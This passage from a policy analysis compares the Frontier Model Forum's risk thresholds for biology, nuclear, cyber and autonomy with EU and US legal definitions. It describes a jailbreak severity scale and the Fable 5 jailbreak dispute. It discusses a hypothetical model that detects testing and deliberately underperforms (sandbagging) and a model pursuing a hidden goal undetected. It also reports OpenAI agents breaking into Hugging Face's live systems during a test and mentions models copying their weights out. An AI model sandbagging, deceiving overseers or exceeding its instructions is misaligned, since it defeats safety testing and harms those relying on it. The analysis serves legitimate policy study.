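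Agents also make the May 2025 threshold harder to apply, because it depends on what a person can do with a model's help, and a user's skill matters less if the agent does most of the work. Of the thresholds the Forum listed in 2025, only OpenAI's mentioned a model that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum acknowledges that greater autonomy could make harmful activity harder to detect or stop, and includes this under "loss of control". It has no workstream on autonomy, so its biologists now handle part of the subject. They have not set a threshold for agents with biological tools, and they list better testing methods as future work.

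### Do members' own reports use these categories?

Companies usually publish a system card, or model card, with a new model, describing how they tested it. If the Forum had standardised biological testing, its influence should be visible in those cards.

In its December 2024 list, the Frontier Model Forum labelled cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI by method, but the companies had written those cards without the taxonomy. The method names were also already in common use, so a later card that mentions "red-teaming" is no evidence of the Forum's influence. A card that used the four domains or the three reporting tiers, or cited one of the briefs, would be much better evidence. It is still unclear whether any card from 2025 or 2026 does so.

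*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives some indirect evidence about how uniform the reports are. It compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time. Each included useful details that the others lacked, so the three Forum members clearly weren't yet reporting the same things. However, they'd had little time to adopt the Forum's reporting tiers, which were published only that March. The comparison also used a different standard, called STREAM, so companies that want a common format now have more than one to choose from.

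### Nuclear and radiological risks

The Forum's work on nuclear risks is newer and much less extensive than its work on biological risks. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is meant to develop shared threat models, tests and safeguards for nuclear and radiological threats. The workstream's main product so far is *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which reports on meetings the Forum held in 2025 with AI developers, nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

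The experts in these meetings were most worried that somebody would steal nuclear material that might be usable in a weapon, or sabotage a civilian nuclear facility and cause a severe release of radiation. They left out weapon design because they could not have discussed it properly without classified information. They thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones, mainly by bringing together public information scattered across many documents.

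Even this might not be much of a change. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), an account of the same project, reports that some experts were unsure how much the latest models add and noted that older software can also sift through large amounts of data.

The Forum doesn't explain why it took up biology first, but the two reports suggest several reasons. In biology, a model can be dangerous because of what it knows. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which governments keep behind fences, alarms and armed guards, so testing a model's nuclear knowledge reveals less about the danger. The Forum even suggests that it may be better to focus on testing security at nuclear facilities than on testing AI models.

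Secrecy is another obstacle. A company can't write a realistic test, or decide how much help is too much, without knowing how real facilities could be attacked, and most of that information is sensitive or classified. Case Lackner and Kara think this may be why AI developers had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. They add that nuclear experts and AI developers had hardly been in contact, whereas biosecurity experts had been working with AI companies for some time.

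Governments have access that companies lack, and they acted earlier on nuclear risks. In October 2023, the White House told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear threats. By August 2025, the department was working with Anthropic to spot dangerous nuclear conversations, according to an Axios headline on the Frontier Model Forum's page. The Forum published its research update five months later, after both the government and Anthropic, a Forum member, had started work on nuclear risks.

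The update sets no thresholds and describes its list of worrying abilities as preliminary, so a developer would change very little after reading it. Case Lackner and Kara recommend stopping models from reconstructing non-public details about nuclear facilities. But they conclude that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community, partly because users can easily disable the safeguards on models with published weights. That conclusion suits AI companies, and the Forum paid for the workshops behind it. However, they present their findings as independent, and their argument about published weights is strong.

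Radiological risks have received even less attention than nuclear ones. The workstream covers them in principle, but both reports deal only with nuclear material and facilities. Case Lackner and Kara say they left out sites holding other highly radioactive materials to keep the project manageable. An attack using a stolen medical or industrial source would therefore fall outside the Forum's published work. Chemical weapons don't have a brief of their own either, although the Forum commented on chemical and biological models to a US agency in December 2024.

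## What has the Forum standardised on cyberattacks and autonomous AI?

The Forum has published less on cyberattacks than on biology. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page listed no publications in September 2025, more than a year after the workstream began, and only one by August 2026. The Forum's February 2026 technical report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, was the first to apply its general advice on frontier AI frameworks to a single kind of risk.

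The Frontier Model Forum published *AI for Cyber Defense* in November 2024, a month before its first brief on biology. *AI for Cyber Defense* dealt mostly with how security teams could use frontier models to search whole codebases for flaws, get a plain-language account of how secure their systems are, and summarise incidents quickly. It also noted that attackers were already using the new tools. By 2026 the Forum was asking when the same skills become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and weighing the help they give defenders against the danger.

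### From an attack to a test

Breaking into an organisation takes a series of steps, which security specialists call a kill chain. An attacker might study the target, find a way in, install malicious software, move to more valuable machines and steal or destroy data. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to describe these steps with catalogues that security teams already use, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' tactics and techniques. It also advises them to state their assumptions about who the attacker is, what skills and tools the attack needs, and which weaknesses they are considering.

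To identify the worst outcomes, the Forum suggests looking at past disasters such as the NotPetya malware and the Morris Worm, and asking security experts what could go wrong next. As in the Forum's general method, developers then look for the steps that stop most attackers today. They can check their guesses against evidence from real break-ins, such as the security firm Mandiant's yearly report, which is based on its own investigations.

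This has an advantage over biology, where there are few real attacks to learn from. But the results go out of date faster. Software makers fix old flaws and introduce new ones all the time, so an ability that looks alarming one year may be a routine part of defence a few years later. The Forum therefore tells developers to keep updating their threat models.

### What makes a cyber capability severe?

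Most computer crime is far too small to count as a catastrophe. Microsoft, for example, uses four levels to distinguish the two. A model that can only gather public information about threats is Low, and one that helps a low-skilled person with phishing or basic impersonation is Medium. A model is High if it gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive or destructive attack, such as one on critical infrastructure.

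The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus on two thresholds for severe cyber risk:

- Non-expert uplift means that a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks.
- An autonomous cyberattack is one that an AI system carries out from start to finish without human intervention. Human hackers need sleep and can attend to only so many targets, while an automated system could attack many targets at once and never stop.

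It also identifies two common signs that an ability is severe. One is finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the developer doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The other is success against well-defended targets, since almost anyone can break into a system that hasn't been updated for years.

The Forum printed its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. The table below sorts their wording by these features.

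| Member | Whom the model helps | New vulnerabilities | Automated attacks | Well-defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Yes | Partly | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | People of low to medium skill; also experts at the top level | Yes | Only small tasks | Yes |
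| OpenAI | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six companies clearly includes both of the thresholds on which the Forum reports a consensus. Microsoft is the only one to mention low-skilled attackers. Amazon's typical attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, which is more than a non-expert would have. Meta and OpenAI write about automating whole attacks but not about the attacker's skill. Google DeepMind's threshold is broad enough to cover either case but doesn't mention either. There is therefore a consensus only in the loose sense that most companies use some version of at least one threshold.

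The members agree more on zero-day vulnerabilities, which five of the six mention. If the Forum wanted a common rule that companies could apply, this would be the obvious place to start.

This comparison is also out of date. In February, the Frontier Model Forum said that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so that statement may no longer be true.

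The Forum leaves several terms undefined. As with biology, it admits that developers have to decide for themselves what "significant" help means. It also found little agreement on what counts as good security, so one company might classify a target as "hardened" when another would consider it ordinary.

It also raises two harder problems. Most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover the best hacking groups, including those that work for states. The Forum thinks such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but acknowledges they could do the most damage. The reassurance about norms seems rather weak, because a company would have to rely on them just when a state had decided to attack.

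The other problem is how to count many small attacks. Suppose one model helps a group do $20 billion of damage to a country's banks, and another helps 20,000 novices do $1 million of damage each. Both cases total $20 billion, which is within the Forum's range for a catastrophe, but no single attack in the second case would be. The Forum lists this as an open question. Meta's framework partly addresses it by including widespread fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes, while Anthropic excludes them from the scope of its cyber safeguards.

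### How good is the evidence?

The Frontier Model Forum describes five ways to test a model's hacking ability. Three of them (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials) are also in its biology taxonomy. The other two are specific to cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent tries to solve a self-contained security puzzle. In a cyber range, it tries to work through a simulated network, which is closer to a real attack.

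Each kind of test can mislead. A model may have seen the answers to a public puzzle during training. It is also told what to find, which a real attacker often doesn't know. Cyber ranges usually have no human defenders, so a noisy attack that a security team would notice within minutes can still succeed. Developers also give their agents different tools, so their scores are hard to compare.

As in biology, the Forum wants companies to weigh several abilities together but can't yet say which combination of evidence is enough. For cyberattacks, the abilities are planning an attack, finding new vulnerabilities, writing complex malware, gaining greater access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without help.

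In the appendix, the Forum lists 44 public documents with cyber tests, but only two of them, both from Meta, include a controlled trial with human participants. Six of the 18 items in its biology list used controlled studies. Non-expert uplift is how much a model helps people who lack expertise, so a test in which the model works alone can't measure it directly. An agent might solve a puzzle that a novice couldn't set up, or a novice might succeed with a model that fails when nobody corrects its mistakes.

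The members haven't settled on common tests either. The Forum names nine public benchmarks that members cite in their reports. Seven are cited by only one member each, and the other two by three. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can fix software bugs, a skill that is relevant to hacking but distinct from it. The list is incomplete, so there may be more overlap than it shows. Still, two companies that both report "strong cyber safeguards" or "low cyber capability" are probably relying on different tests.

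### Skills that serve attackers and defenders

On cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum says developers must consider the benefits to defenders as well as the risk from attackers, because both use many of the same methods. Security teams look for flaws in software every day, whereas very few people ever need instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. A model that refused every question about hacking would be useless to the people who protect hospitals and power stations.

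It suggests the same five groups of safeguards as for biology but explains how they work differently for cyberattacks. Companies can train a model to explain how a kind of attack works and how to prevent it, but to refuse to provide a working tool. Software that screens requests has to consider who is asking and what the target is, because the text alone often doesn't reveal the purpose. Even then, the Forum calls detecting malicious intent "very difficult".

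Another option is to give defenders the model first. Suppose it can find a serious flaw in hospital software within an hour. The software's maker gets early access and publishes a fix on day 1, and the hospitals finish installing it by day 30. If the developer releases the model to everyone on day 10, attackers have up to 20 days to find the same flaw in hospitals that haven't updated. Waiting until day 30 denies attackers that time, at least for this flaw.

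A criminal can fake credentials to get early access, and an employee at a trusted company can misuse the model. The Forum also points out that small organisations may not have the staff to pass a strict vetting process. A large bank could therefore get better protection while a local water company, which may need it more, has to wait.

The Forum doesn't say how much help for defenders would justify a given risk, so each member still has to decide for itself. It says companies can explain their decisions, but that the trade-off also needs input from policymakers, security experts and others.

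Anthropic drew one in 2026 for its model Fable 5, sorting requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It intends to block the first two until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts, even though much of the high-risk dual-use work is legitimate professional work. It also blocks a good deal of low-risk dual use as a safety margin.

Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but it doesn't aim to block searches for those they can. It reasons that if many models can already find a vulnerability, defenders benefit from having another model that can. The limit depends on what other models can do, so Fable 5's permitted abilities could grow simply because a competitor released a stronger model.

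### A common scale for jailbreaks

No safeguard works every time, so developers regularly receive reports of jailbreaks. These range from ones that only get a model to repeat textbook material to ones that could give a criminal a serious weapon. Without a common scale, a researcher and a company can disagree about whether a jailbreak is urgent. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave complains that companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to act. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers.

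In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks that unlock cyber abilities. It scores each one on four dimensions. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each score runs from zero to three:

| Dimension | What it measures | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What the attacker gets beyond existing tools and models | Nothing new | About as much as from the model without safeguards |
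| Capability scope | How many kinds of attack it works for | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds |
| Ease of deployment | How much skill and effort it takes to use | Constant expert guidance | A novice can automate the task |
| Ease of discovery | How hard it is to find | Great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two dimensions measure severity and the other two likelihood. Together they produce a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that gives no more help than a search engine would score 0, 3, 3 and 3 if it worked for every kind of attack, a child could use it and everyone knew about it. A secret, fairly narrow jailbreak that unlocks everything the model can do in one area would score 3, 1, 2 and 0. The first has the higher total, 9 to 6, but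 the company would deal with the second one first because jailbreaks with no capability gain are outside the scale's scope.

Comparison with existing tools makes sense when a company is deciding what to fix this week, since blocking one route to something freely available elsewhere protects nobody. But the comparison changes over time, so using it to measure danger allows the same risk creep as the marginal baselines in members' frameworks.

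The framework is also untested. The Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. Until then, the numbers may look more precise than they are. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum advises against relying on the scale during the public comment period, which ends on 21 December 2026.

If the scale works, it could settle some of the arguments over severity that Gleave describes. His other complaint would remain, because the Forum presents the scale as a way to set priorities, and its announcement doesn't include a deadline for fixing even a critical jailbreak or a promise to tell the researcher what happened.

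### Is this the scale that the White House wanted?

Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026 because of a dispute over one possible jailbreak. *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, an issue of the Transformer newsletter from that month, describes what was known at the time. Soon after the model's release, researchers at Amazon got it to disclose flaws in some software code. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with the Trump administration, which was alarmed. An independent security expert thought the findings weren't a big deal. A week after the model went off the market, it was still unclear whether the researchers had found a jailbreak and, if so, whether it was severe.

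Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum and had signed its information-sharing agreement the year before. Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic, but the two companies had no agreed way to tell officials how bad the problem was.

Transformer also relayed a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for jailbreaks. These would cover how far someone had bypassed the safeguards, what abilities this exposed, and the practical consequences. Anthropic then published a draft severity scale when it brought Fable 5 back, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic said industry partners and the government had given feedback.

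The Forum's framework closely resembles that draft. Anthropic's four dimensions are capability gain, breadth of capability gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which match the Forum's four under slightly different names. Both scales discount abilities that attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

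The two differ in some details. Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to expert-level output that could have severe consequences, or to output that greatly speeds up experts. The Forum, according to Tom's Hardware, bases its top score on how the jailbroken model compares with the same model without safeguards. Completely bypassing a middling model's safeguards might therefore score higher with the Forum than with Anthropic. Anthropic also lets assessors raise the calculated rating, but never lower it.

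The framework meets the need that Politico described, and officials probably had some indirect influence on it through Anthropic's draft, but the evidence doesn't show more than that. Politico wrote about Anthropic, not the Forum, and the Forum's announcement doesn't mention the White House. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic's draft was the starting point, despite the striking similarity. There is also no sign that the White House has adopted the framework. If the likeness isn't a coincidence, the Forum's contribution was to take one member's scale, drafted under government pressure, and get its competitors to support it.

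### Autonomy, the domain without a brief

In June 2025 the Forum named advanced autonomous behaviour as a consensus domain and acknowledged there were no established ways to assess it. It has not published a brief or technical report on the subject since. By 10 September 2026 it had published five briefs on biology and none with autonomy, loss of control or self-improvement in the title. Cyber falls in between, with one brief, one technical report and now the jailbreak scale. It was also the subject of Meserole's testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026).

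The Forum's writing on autonomy is scattered through texts on other subjects. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, it warned that developers may increasingly need to consider "capabilities that might undermine assessment reliability itself". Suppose a company will add safeguards to any model that can complete 15 of 20 AI research tasks. A model that can complete 18 recognises that it is being tested and deliberately fails eight of those. It scores 10, so the company releases it without the safeguards.

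A model that can do this could also hide its knowledge of viruses or hacking. Autonomy is therefore a danger in itself that could also make the tests for biological and cyber risks worthless. In its cyber report ten months later, the Frontier Model Forum still listed models that conceal their abilities among the problems for future work.

The Forum's description of autonomous AI also shifts. Its report on the three domains began with AI systems that act against human intentions and then added rapid self-improvement. Twelve days later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) left out the first part and introduced the domain as systems that could repeatedly improve themselves or do AI research on their own. The later wording leaves room for other examples, but a company that started from it would test for research skill, while the earlier description would lead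 it to test for deception.

Two briefs from 2026 are closely related to the subject. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* concerns whether people can monitor a model through the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* is about securing systems that act on a user's behalf. Both could help a company control an autonomous system, but judging by their titles, neither appears to compare the levels at which members would act, a comparison that has existed for biology since May 2025.

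The lack of test methods explains only part of this. The Forum set out its members' biological thresholds side by side even though nobody had defined "significant" help with a biological weapon either. It could do the same with the thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have for automated AI research or self-improvement. Biology also had a community of outside experts whom the Forum could invite to its meetings, though researchers had been working on loss of control for years before 2023.

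A less comfortable explanation is that developers want models that can do AI research. A company gives up very little by refusing to help make a nerve agent, but a strict common rule on automated research would slow down work on which the members compete. Discussing the tests in detail might also reveal how far each member has got. There is no direct evidence that these concerns held the Forum back, but they may well have made agreement harder.

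The gap has become more important since 2025. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in November, in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, that a report on Anthropic and new evidence from OpenAI had added to fears that AI would soon train a more powerful successor without human help. By then a bill in Congress had made self-improvement a separate category of catastrophic risk.

The Forum also uses "autonomous" in two senses. In an autonomous cyberattack, a person may choose the target and let the model do the rest. Advanced autonomous behaviour includes a model doing something nobody wanted. Both can happen at once. In 2026, during an internal cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report.

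Incidents like this are cyberattacks without an outside criminal, so a company that tests hacking skill and obedience separately could miss the danger of a model that hacks well and exceeds its instructions. The Frontier Model Forum's publication list of 10 September included nothing about the incidents. Its later jailbreak scale rates ways for people to get past a model's safeguards and does not cover agents that exceed their instructions on their own.

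## How closely do laws and safety institutes match the Forum's list?

Nearly every official list of severe AI risks covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most also cover AI systems that escape human control. These categories are similar to the three domains that the Forum reported in June 2025, but their definitions match less well. Under California's law, a cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes an attack that a criminal plans with a model's help but carries out himself. The EU's list is closer to the Forum's, but it adds a fourth risk, the manipulation of large numbers of people.

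### What the texts are and whom they bind

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Recital 110, in the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles, gives examples including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber abilities, problems of control, models that copy themselves or train other models, disinformation, discrimination, and disruption of critical sectors.

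A recital isn't legally binding, so the practical list is the one in the safety chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Companies that sign this chapter must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists every Forum member except Meta as a signatory, so five of the Forum's six members have agreed to assess a risk that isn't on the Forum's list. Meta has the same duties under the Act but has to show another way that it meets them.

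California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework for managing "catastrophic risk", a term it defines. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

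The amended New York law defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. The two laws therefore share one list and don't count as separate judgements about which risks matter.

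The same is true of much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that keeps most of California's definition. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in committee that September. If Congress passed it, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers in this area.

The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, names the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related statutes that the bill would displace. SB 315 is notable for requiring audits. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that these audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant without assessing whether its framework is adequate.

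The remaining texts guide or inform developers but don't bind them. NIST, the US standards agency, published a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, AI 800-1, in January 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got its current name that June, when the Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British government had renamed its own institute in February and focused it on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also studies autonomous systems and AI's influence on people.

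For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The report covers loss of control and cyberattacks alongside unreliable products and effects on jobs, so a risk's inclusion doesn't mean the experts considered it catastrophic.

### The lists side by side

| Text | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Other risks | Numerical definition of catastrophe |
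|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum, June 2025 | All four | Yes | Acting against human intentions | Yes, as part of autonomy | No | No | Tens of billions of dollars; no number of deaths |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | All four | Yes | Yes, including self-replication | Models training other models | Disinformation | Accidents, discrimination, privacy and more | None |
| EU code of practice | All four | Yes | Yes | As a source of risk | Yes | Companies must look for more | None |
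| California SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | All four | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Evading control | No | No | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | All four | As in California, plus help with a cyber weapon | Evading control | No | No | As in California | As in California |
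| NIST AI 800-1, January 2025 draft | Mainly chemical and biological | Yes | Outside its scope | No | Not in detail | Other deliberate misuse | None |
| CAISI, June 2025 remit | Chemical and biological | Yes | Not named | Not named | Foreign influence through foreign models | Backdoors in foreign models | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes, in its research | Not a separate heading | Yes, in its research | Fraud, child sexual abuse | None |
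| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Not a separate heading | Yes | AI-generated content used in crime, unreliable systems, jobs, human autonomy | None |

Lawmakers include all four kinds of CBRN weapon, while the testers and scientists mostly write about chemical and biological ones. The Forum's members are split in a similar way. A legislator can easily add radiological and nuclear weapons to a definition, but a tester who adds them needs a way to measure the risk.

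The column for automated AI research has the fewest clear entries. The Forum treats it as one of the two parts of advanced autonomous behaviour, but neither the California definition nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced mentions it. By November 2026, a bill in Congress had made self-improvement a separate category. A model that does its developer's research could still fall outside every category in California's law, however consequential it is.

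### Weapons, and help that people could get elsewhere

The EU code and the Forum's report match closely on CBRN. The code covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people, which is the Forum's main concern, and models that significantly increase the harm an attack could do. This second category gives more weight to experts and states, which several members' thresholds neglect. The code also covers accidents, such as a well-meaning laboratory releasing a pathogen after following a model's bad advice, while the Forum writes only of "threats" and people who want weapons.

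California's definition requires "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, without specifying who receives it. A model that taught a beginner undergraduate-level technique might be a serious danger under the Forum's approach, because many attackers fail at basic laboratory work. A company could argue that such help isn't expert-level. But diagnosing a beginner's mistakes usually takes an expert, so one could also argue that the help is expert-level even if the technique is simple. The legislature's definitions don't settle the point.

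California's law settles what to compare a model with, a question the Forum left open in June 2025. The law excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore defend its model's answers by showing that a textbook or search engine provides similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does. This prevents much of the "risk creep" from one release to the next that worried the Forum.

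The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but its main clause covers assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of expert-level assistance. If a free model already coaches people through making a nerve agent, a developer might argue that the same coaching from its own model is publicly available and so doesn't count. The exclusion doesn't treat other AI models as public sources, which suggests that Congress wouldn't want this reading. But the exclusion applies to "information" and the new clause to "assistance", so lawyers could still dispute the point.

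### Who carries out the cyberattack?

Suppose a gang that wants to black out a city uses a model to find an unknown flaw in the grid's software and write the code to exploit it, and then gang members run the attack themselves. This is a typical advanced cyber threat for the Forum. The EU code also covers it, naming automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation among the ways a model could lower the barriers to a large attack.

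The gang's attack doesn't fit California's definition, because people were in charge throughout. California covers a cyberattack only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the gang had named the city and left the rest to the model, the attack would probably have qualified. In February 2026, the Forum reported a consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for autonomous attacks and one for help given to non-experts. California's definition covers the first but misses most of the second.

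The law's opening findings are much closer to the Forum's list than the definition is. In them, the California legislature expresses concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", which nearly match the Forum's three domains. But companies have to follow the definition, which doesn't cover the gang's hacking even though the findings do.

The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop. It doesn't define "cyber weapon", though it defines 22 other terms. Code that wipes a power company's computers is presumably one. A description of an unpatched flaw, which a security team would need to fix it, is harder to classify, and so is a scanning tool that both attackers and defenders use every day. The Forum has the same difficulty, but a company that gets it wrong under the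 bill could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

In another respect, all three American texts go further than the Forum. They cover acts by an unsupervised model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. For example, a firm might set thousands of AI agents to collect payments without supervising them, and the agents might take $1.2 billion by sending convincing fake invoices to large companies. California would count this as theft by false pretence. It has no obvious place on the Forum's list, because nobody has hacked anything and, if the firm wanted the agents to cheat, they haven't disobeyed anyone.

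### Three ideas of lost control

"Advanced autonomous behaviour", "evading control" and "loss of control" sound like three names for one thing. The definitions show otherwise:

- The Frontier Model Forum means AI systems that act against human intentions or values, or that improve themselves so fast that people can't keep up.
- California's lawmakers mean a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".
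- The EU code means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

All three cover a model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to turn it off, if the harm is large enough. They differ on less extreme cases.

Suppose a model manages a hospital group's medicine supplies and has picked up an odd goal in training, such as keeping recorded stock levels high. It quietly delays deliveries to patients who need them, and the staff don't notice for months, though they could switch it off at any moment. This is the Forum's kind of risk because the model is acting against human intentions. But it isn't clear that the model has evaded anyone's control, because it never left its system or resisted a command. The EU code falls somewhere in between. It lists deception and misalignment with human intent as possible causes of losing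 control, but an official would still have to decide whether people who can shut a model down have lost the ability to direct it "reliably".

Suppose a developer hands all its research to a model that follows instructions, and progress becomes ten times faster. The Forum's definition covers this. California's doesn't, because the model hasn't evaded anyone's control and there is no single incident. The EU code covers it only if people lose control of the model as a result, but signatories must still consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they look for sources of risk.

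These differences would matter under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", for up to 90 days at a time after a final order. According to Rep. Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The Secretary couldn't use this power against a runaway research programme that still followed instructions and hadn't hurt anyone, because it wouldn't meet the definition.

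California has a partial remedy for this. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk of a model getting around its overseers. They must also send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Covering internal use makes sense because automated research would happen inside a company before it sold anything. But the duty is still limited to catastrophic risk as the law defines it, and a company using a model for research could truthfully report that the model had not evaded oversight.

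### How much harm is catastrophic?

The Forum's scale starts at tens of billions of dollars in damage. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act set a threshold at least ten times lower, at more than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The Forum gives no figure for deaths, but it cited a British definition of a catastrophe that starts at more than 1,000. That is about 20 times the American number, which also includes serious injuries.

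An event that killed 51 people would count as "moderate" in the UK's National Risk Register, the third of its five levels. So would damage of just over $1 billion, since that is still in the hundreds of millions of pounds. American legislators have therefore set their threshold for a catastrophe two levels below the one the Forum quoted.

A Forum member that built its framework around the Forum's figure would miss risks that California requires it to manage. California's law clearly covers a model that could help somebody cause a chemical attack with 200 deaths and $3 billion of damage. The Forum's phrase "severe harm to many people" might also cover it, but the Forum's report doesn't make clear whether 200 people count as "many".

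But the statutes cover a narrower range of economic harm. They count "damage to, or loss of, property", while the Forum counts economic damage in general. Suppose a blackout destroys $300 million of equipment and costs businesses $15 billion in lost sales. That would be large enough for the Forum's list. It would be large enough for California's law only if lost sales count as lost property, and the law's definition of property, which covers both tangible and intangible kinds, doesn't settle that. California's law excludes falls in share value, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and so does the FRONTIER Act. Most of the damage from a stock market crash therefore wouldn't count under either.

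The harm must also come from a single incident. In its cyber report, the Forum left open how to count 20,000 small attacks that each cause $1 million in damage. American legislators have largely answered that question, since none of those attacks would come near the threshold alone. But the meaning of "single incident" is still open to argument. If one AI system carried out all 20,000 attacks in a weekend on one instruction, a prosecutor could reasonably call that one incident.

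The EU sets no figure. The Act's test is whether a risk has a "significant impact" on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to the recitals of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, signatories agree to read the code's list in light of the probability and severity of harm in cases of doubt. The lack of a figure makes it easier to include harms that are hard to value in money, such as a distorted election, but harder for a company to know in advance whether it has crossed the threshold and for outsiders to prove that it has.

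### Reporting something smaller than a catastrophe

Officials also have to decide what companies must report when something goes wrong on a smaller scale. The thresholds for these reports are much lower and vary more.

Signatories of the EU code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights within fifteen. Cybersecurity breaches include cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The code does not require a minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage before an incident must be reported.

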